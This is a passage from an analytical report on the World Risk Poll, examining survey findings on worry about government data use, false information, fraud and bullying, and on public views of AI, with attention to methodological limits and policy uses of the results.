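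There is still a good case for treating worry as a sign of low trust. Trusting an institution with personal information largely means expecting it to use that information only as agreed, and someone who worries about unauthorised use is unsure that it will. The large gaps by confidence in Hong Kong and the United States support this reading, as do surveys that ask about trust directly. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of OECD countries, 32% of people said they trusted the government with data collected about them through digital tools and AI, and 37% said they did not. In a separate survey in 2025, 32% were confident that government agencies using AI would protect personal information.

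Those results suggest that trust is scarce, but they do not show that most people are distrustful, because about three in ten people in the 2024 survey took neither side. Results also vary by country and question. Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* reports that 57% of people in New Zealand in 2023 and 60% in 2025 regarded the public sector's use of data as legitimate. The Poll supports the claim that most internet users were at least somewhat worried about their government using their data without permission, which is narrower than the headline.

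### Bullying, false information and fraud in 2019

Two years earlier, Gallup had asked internet users, yes or no, whether they worried about three other harms. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, 57% worried about receiving false information, 45% about fraud and 30% about online bullying, and 71% worried about at least one of the three.

People reported these worries when interviewers named them, but few raised them unprompted. *Global Fears of Disinformation* (Knuutila, Neudert and Howard, 2020) found that when Gallup asked people for the greatest risk to their safety in daily life, only about 2% mentioned technology, compared with 18% who mentioned violence and 15% traffic accidents. Gallup did not ask how much people worried or which online harm worried them most, but some of the publicity reported the results as if it had. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Fake news number one cyber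 worry* describes false information as a "major concern" for 57% of users, and Computer Weekly's *Fake news tops list of online concerns worldwide* says it was their biggest concern.

Fraud worried older people more, while bullying worried the young.

| Age | False information (%) | Fraud (%) | Bullying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–29 | 57 | 42 | 34 |
| 30–49 | 56 | 45 | 30 |
| 50–64 | 57 | 49 | 26 |
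| 65 and over | 60 | 55 | 21 |

In low-income countries, 53% of internet users worried about bullying, compared with 23% in high-income countries. The Foundation attributes much of the variation between countries to age, since users in low-income countries are young. But age can explain at most about 13 points of this 30-point gap, because that was the worldwide difference between the youngest users (under 30) and the oldest (over 65). The gap between women and men also varied by region. In Latin America, 51% of women and 38% of men worried about online harassment, according to Knuutila and colleagues, while the worldwide gap was four points.

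The 2019 results on fraud are hard to reconcile with the 2021 results on data theft. Interviewers in 2019 described fraud as "someone stealing your bank information or your money", which overlaps with theft of personal information. Yet worry about fraud rose with age and education, while worry about data theft fell with both. Western Europeans were among the most worried about fraud, including 78% of users in Portugal and 69% in the United Kingdom, but Northern/Western Europe had one of the lowest shares of people very worried about data theft.

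The answer options may explain much of this, because the Foundation's 2021 comparisons by age and education count only people who were very worried, while a yes in 2019 could also mean mild worry. When the somewhat worried are included, 73% of users in Northern/Western Europe worried about theft. Older people may also have been worried, but only somewhat. Someone could check this with the published data. Until then, neither age pattern is a safe basis for deciding who needs warnings about online crime.

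### Why some countries worry more about false information

Worry about false information ranged from 87% of internet users in Malawi to 3% in Turkmenistan, with India at 27% and Lithuania at 26%. It correlated moderately with income inequality across 131 countries (0.431), although the Foundation calls the two "strongly related". Inequality statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation between countries.

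Knuutila, Neudert and Howard (2022), in *Who is afraid of fake news?*, examined more possible causes at once. They applied logistic regression to the answers of 89,613 internet users in 142 countries. This method estimates how each trait is related to the odds of a yes answer while holding the others constant. The traits included sex, age, education, income and region. For each country, they added its type of government, its press freedom, and experts' ratings of how often governments and parties spread false information.

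According to the article, people in liberal democracies were 24% more likely to worry than people in electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections for national office but fall short of democracy. People in closed autocracies, which hold no such elections, were 30% less likely to worry than people in electoral autocracies. These percentages are changes in odds, so they make the differences look larger than they are. If 58.5% of people in electoral autocracies worry, which is the article's average for all internet users, the odds are 0.585/0.415, or 1.41. Raising those odds by 24% gives 1.75, which corresponds to 64% of people worrying, and lowering them by 30% corresponds to about 50%.

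Neither press freedom nor the experts' ratings had a detectable link with worry. But the ratings cover only falsehoods spread by governments and parties, so worry could still be linked to how often people encounter rumours, scams or false health advice.

The finding on democracy does not fit the Foundation's explanation that weak institutions make people worry more about data theft. Knuutila and colleagues suggest that heavy public debate about misinformation may have raised concern in Europe and North America. Alternatively, people in closed autocracies may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they receive false information. Turkmenistan's 3% is so low that it is hard to trust, and 0% of respondents there said they worried about fraud.

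The model predicts individuals' answers only slightly better than the overall average does, with a pseudo-R² of 0.03, where 0 means no improvement. The article also describes no adjustment for people in the same country sharing a government and press. Without one, the analysis treats thousands of people in one country as independent evidence about its institutions, which makes the national results look more certain than they are.

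Some results for individuals are doubtful too. The article reports that worry fell with age, from 61% among people under 30 to 54% among those aged 65 and over, but the Foundation found almost no difference in the same interviews. This may be because the researchers weighted countries differently. The article also reports that people on low incomes worried most, at 68%, but its table appears to swap the labels for personal and country income. The rows labelled as country income run from the "poorest 20%" to the "richest 20%", which is how the Poll groups individuals, and they show almost no difference (58.7% to 58.5%). The 68% is probably the figure for low-income countries.

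Knuutila and colleagues recommend awareness campaigns in places where false information is common but few people worry about it. Such campaigns would make sense if people there do not know about the problem, but would do little to help people who know about it and are unwilling to tell an interviewer.

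## Do the findings still describe world opinion?

The World Risk Poll's figures on AI and personal data describe opinion in 2021, and no later wave shows how much it has changed. Gallup carried out the interviews between April 2021 and March 2022, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at least eight months after the last interview.

In its 2022 report, Lloyd's Register Foundation wrote that many people's main contact with AI was through voice assistants such as Siri, Bixby and Alexa. More than a billion people now use AI. Someone who uses a chatbot at work is judging something different from the "machines or robots" in the Poll's question. Using such tools could make people more hopeful, because they find them useful, or more fearful, because they see which jobs the tools might replace. But a billion people is about a sixth of the world's population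 aged 15 and over, so many people's opinions of AI probably still rest on what they have heard.

The questions on personal data are also out of date, because they covered theft, government use and marketing, but not companies training AI on what people post or type. Only internet users answered them, and that population has changed since 2021, with many of the new users living in poorer countries. Strong worry about data theft was unusually common among users in sub-Saharan Africa. If new users there feel the same way, they will push up the world figure even if nobody has changed their mind.

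### What the Foundation asked in 2025

For the 2025 wave, Lloyd's Register Foundation and Gallup concentrated on subjects the Poll already covered. The Foundation's *Methodology* (2026) lists three priorities: harm from weather and poor air, warnings before disasters, and what people think others in their country believe about climate change. Gallup tested the proposed questions in interviews with 90 people in eight countries. The final choice depended on those tests, expert advice, the space available, the likely value of the answers and each question's fit with the Foundation's research priorities.

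The methodology mentions AI and personal data as topics added in earlier waves, but does not explain why they were left out. Lack of space is a plausible reason, since it was partly why the proposed questions on transport were dropped. The Foundation may also have seen AI as less central to its work than physical hazards, but it does not say so.

Lloyd's Register Foundation published five reports from this wave in 2026, on everyday risk, climate change, disaster recovery, early warnings and resilience. *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) covers worry about ten everyday hazards, none of them digital. *Alone together* (2026) argues that people underestimate how much their fellow citizens worry about climate change, and that this holds back action. In 2025, Gallup asked about digital technology mainly as a source of help, in questions about whether disaster warnings had reached people through the internet,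 text messages or WhatsApp. *Warned but not ready, global poll finds* (2026) reports that more than a third of those who received a warning could not act on it.

Questions about AI could return in a later wave. Lloyd's Register Foundation invites outsiders to propose topics and judges them on potential impact, fit with its mission and feasibility. But answers to a new AI question would not be strictly comparable with those from 2021, partly because the survey mode in China has changed. In the United States, Gallup also now telephones members of a standing panel that it recruited by dialling random numbers. That panel is still a probability sample, but people who agree to join one may differ from those who answer a single call.

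### Why the open question cannot fill the gap

Every wave has asked people to name the greatest risk to their safety in daily life, and very few have named the internet or technology. In 2021 the share was below 0.5%. For 2019, Lloyd's Register Foundation's comparison with 2021 puts it at 1% or less, while Knuutila and colleagues gave about 2%, perhaps because they included more countries. In 2023 it was below 3%, the cut-off for the chart in the Foundation's *What the world worries about* (2024). Road traffic still came first in 2025. The Foundation says it will release the individual answers, which would give the exact share for technology.

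Because people name only their greatest risk, these figures cannot show whether lesser worries about technology have grown. Widespread concerns can score low on this measure. In 2023, only 6% of people named climate change or severe weather as their greatest daily risk, but 72% called climate change a threat to their country when interviewers asked about it directly. Even Covid-19 was the top risk for only 7% in 2021.

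The question's wording also makes people less likely to mention AI, because "safety in daily life" brings to mind injury and illness more readily than biased software or a stolen password. Interviewers must then put each reply in a single category, so they could record a fear of losing a job to a machine under "economy" and a fear of online fraud under "crime".

### Which patterns are likely to have lasted?

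Pew Research Center, Ipsos, and the University of Melbourne with KPMG have surveyed people in many countries about AI more recently. They use their own questions, so a gap between their results and the Poll's could come from the wording, the countries or the sample as easily as from a change in opinion.

Eastern Asia's optimism is the regional pattern in the Poll most likely to have lasted, because it held steady from 2019 to 2021. Northern America was unenthusiastic in both surveys, but pessimism in poorer countries appeared only in 2021.

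Ipsos found more optimism in emerging economies in late 2021, but it interviewed people online, and online surveys miss most of the population in poorer countries. The Poll's figures make it possible to estimate how much this omission affects the result.

Internet users in poor regions are much better educated than the population as a whole. In Eastern Africa, 55% of people had no more than primary schooling, but only 12% of that group had been online in the past month, compared with 29% of the whole population. This group therefore made up about 23% of internet users there (0.55 × 0.12 ÷ 0.29). The same calculation gives 25% in Central/Western Africa, where the group was 57% of the population, and 36% in Southern Asia, where it was 65%.

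Worldwide, people with internet access were also 16 points more likely than others to expect AI to help, and 6 points less likely to expect harm (26% against 32%). If *i* is the share of a population that is online and *g* is the gap in optimism between people online and offline, a survey that reaches only internet users will overstate optimism by (1 − *i*) × *g*. The table applies the two worldwide gaps to three regions, counting people as online if they used the internet in the past month.

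| Region | Whole population, 2021: help / harm (%) | Estimate for internet users only: help / harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Asia | 31 / 36 | 42 / 32 |
| Central/Western Africa | 30 / 37 | 42 / 33 |
| Eastern Africa | 22 / 51 | 33 / 47 |

Leaving out people who are offline would turn a pessimistic result into an optimistic one in two of the three regions, but not in Eastern Africa. If an online survey found optimism there, it would have to be for another reason, such as a different question or a real change of view.

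These estimates are probably too high, because the 16-point gap partly reflects where internet users live. If the true gap within Southern Asia were five points, an online survey would overstate optimism there by only three or four points, and opinion would look about evenly split. But commercial panels could add further bias, because their volunteers may be keener on technology than other internet users.

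Online surveys are therefore weak evidence against the Poll's finding on poorer countries, especially where few people are online. They are much more reliable for comparing rich countries. In high-income countries, where 89% of people were online in 2021, the same formula gives an error of less than two points.

A survey that repeats the same questions in one country is better at showing change. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, set up such a survey in Britain. The *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* describes 2021 as a year in which the pandemic forced people to deal with the digital world in new ways. Its starting point is therefore close to the time of the Poll's interviews, so later rounds are useful for following British opinion through the arrival of chatbots. They cannot show how opinion changed in countries where most people were offline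 in 2021.

### What the report asked of policymakers

*A Digital World* recommends that governments extend legal protection against the misuse of personal data, widen internet access and reduce the risk that AI will discriminate. It also recommends teaching people to use digital tools safely and having regulators work with ethics experts, industry and local groups.

The case for wider internet access is the best supported. The Poll found large gaps in who was online by income, schooling and sex. The Foundation adds that in low-income countries, 52% of people with internet access thought they could protect themselves and their families in a disaster, compared with 36% of those without. People with access also tend to be richer and better educated, so access itself may not explain their confidence.

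The Foundation cites United Nations figures showing that 71% of countries had data and privacy laws, but only 48% of the least developed countries did. These figures do not show that passing such laws makes people feel safer, and the Poll did not ask respondents whether they knew what legal protection they had.

The report's conclusion warns that people who fear digital technology may avoid it and fall behind. That concern is reasonable, but the Poll cannot test it because Gallup did not ask offline respondents about their personal data.

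The recommendation on discrimination is based more on outside research about biased algorithms than on the Poll, where experience of discrimination made little difference to views of AI worldwide. Governments have good reason to prevent biased decisions even if few people expect such decisions.

### Who has used the results?

Researchers, journalists and data publishers have used the Poll's results on AI. In 2020, Neudert and colleagues at Oxford made the most direct attempt to apply them to policy, using the 2019 answers to argue that governments adopting AI would need inclusive design and well-informed purchasing. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI finds new Oxford study*, their study was the second in a series from the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, which aims to advise world leaders on using AI in public administration.

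The advice may be sound, but the survey only loosely supports it, because the question was about AI in general, not public services. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020) also introduced the results too narrowly, as opinions on "using AI in decision-making", although someone who expected harm from AI could have been thinking of factory robots or weapons.

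Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, has republished the answers on AI and driverless cars. This makes them easy to find and reuse, but readers can easily mistake them for current opinion. According to the website's 2023 description of the source, the Poll will run again in 2023 and 2025, so readers might expect newer figures on AI.

None of these uses shows that a government changed a law or a programme because of the Poll. The timing also rules out some claims of influence. The United Nations human rights chief called for a moratorium on high-risk AI systems in September 2021, while Gallup was still interviewing, and the European Union had already proposed its Artificial Intelligence Act when *A Digital World* came out. The Foundation cites both the call and the proposal as background. Evidence of influence would be a policy document that based a decision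 on the Poll's figures, or an official who explained how the figures had changed a decision.
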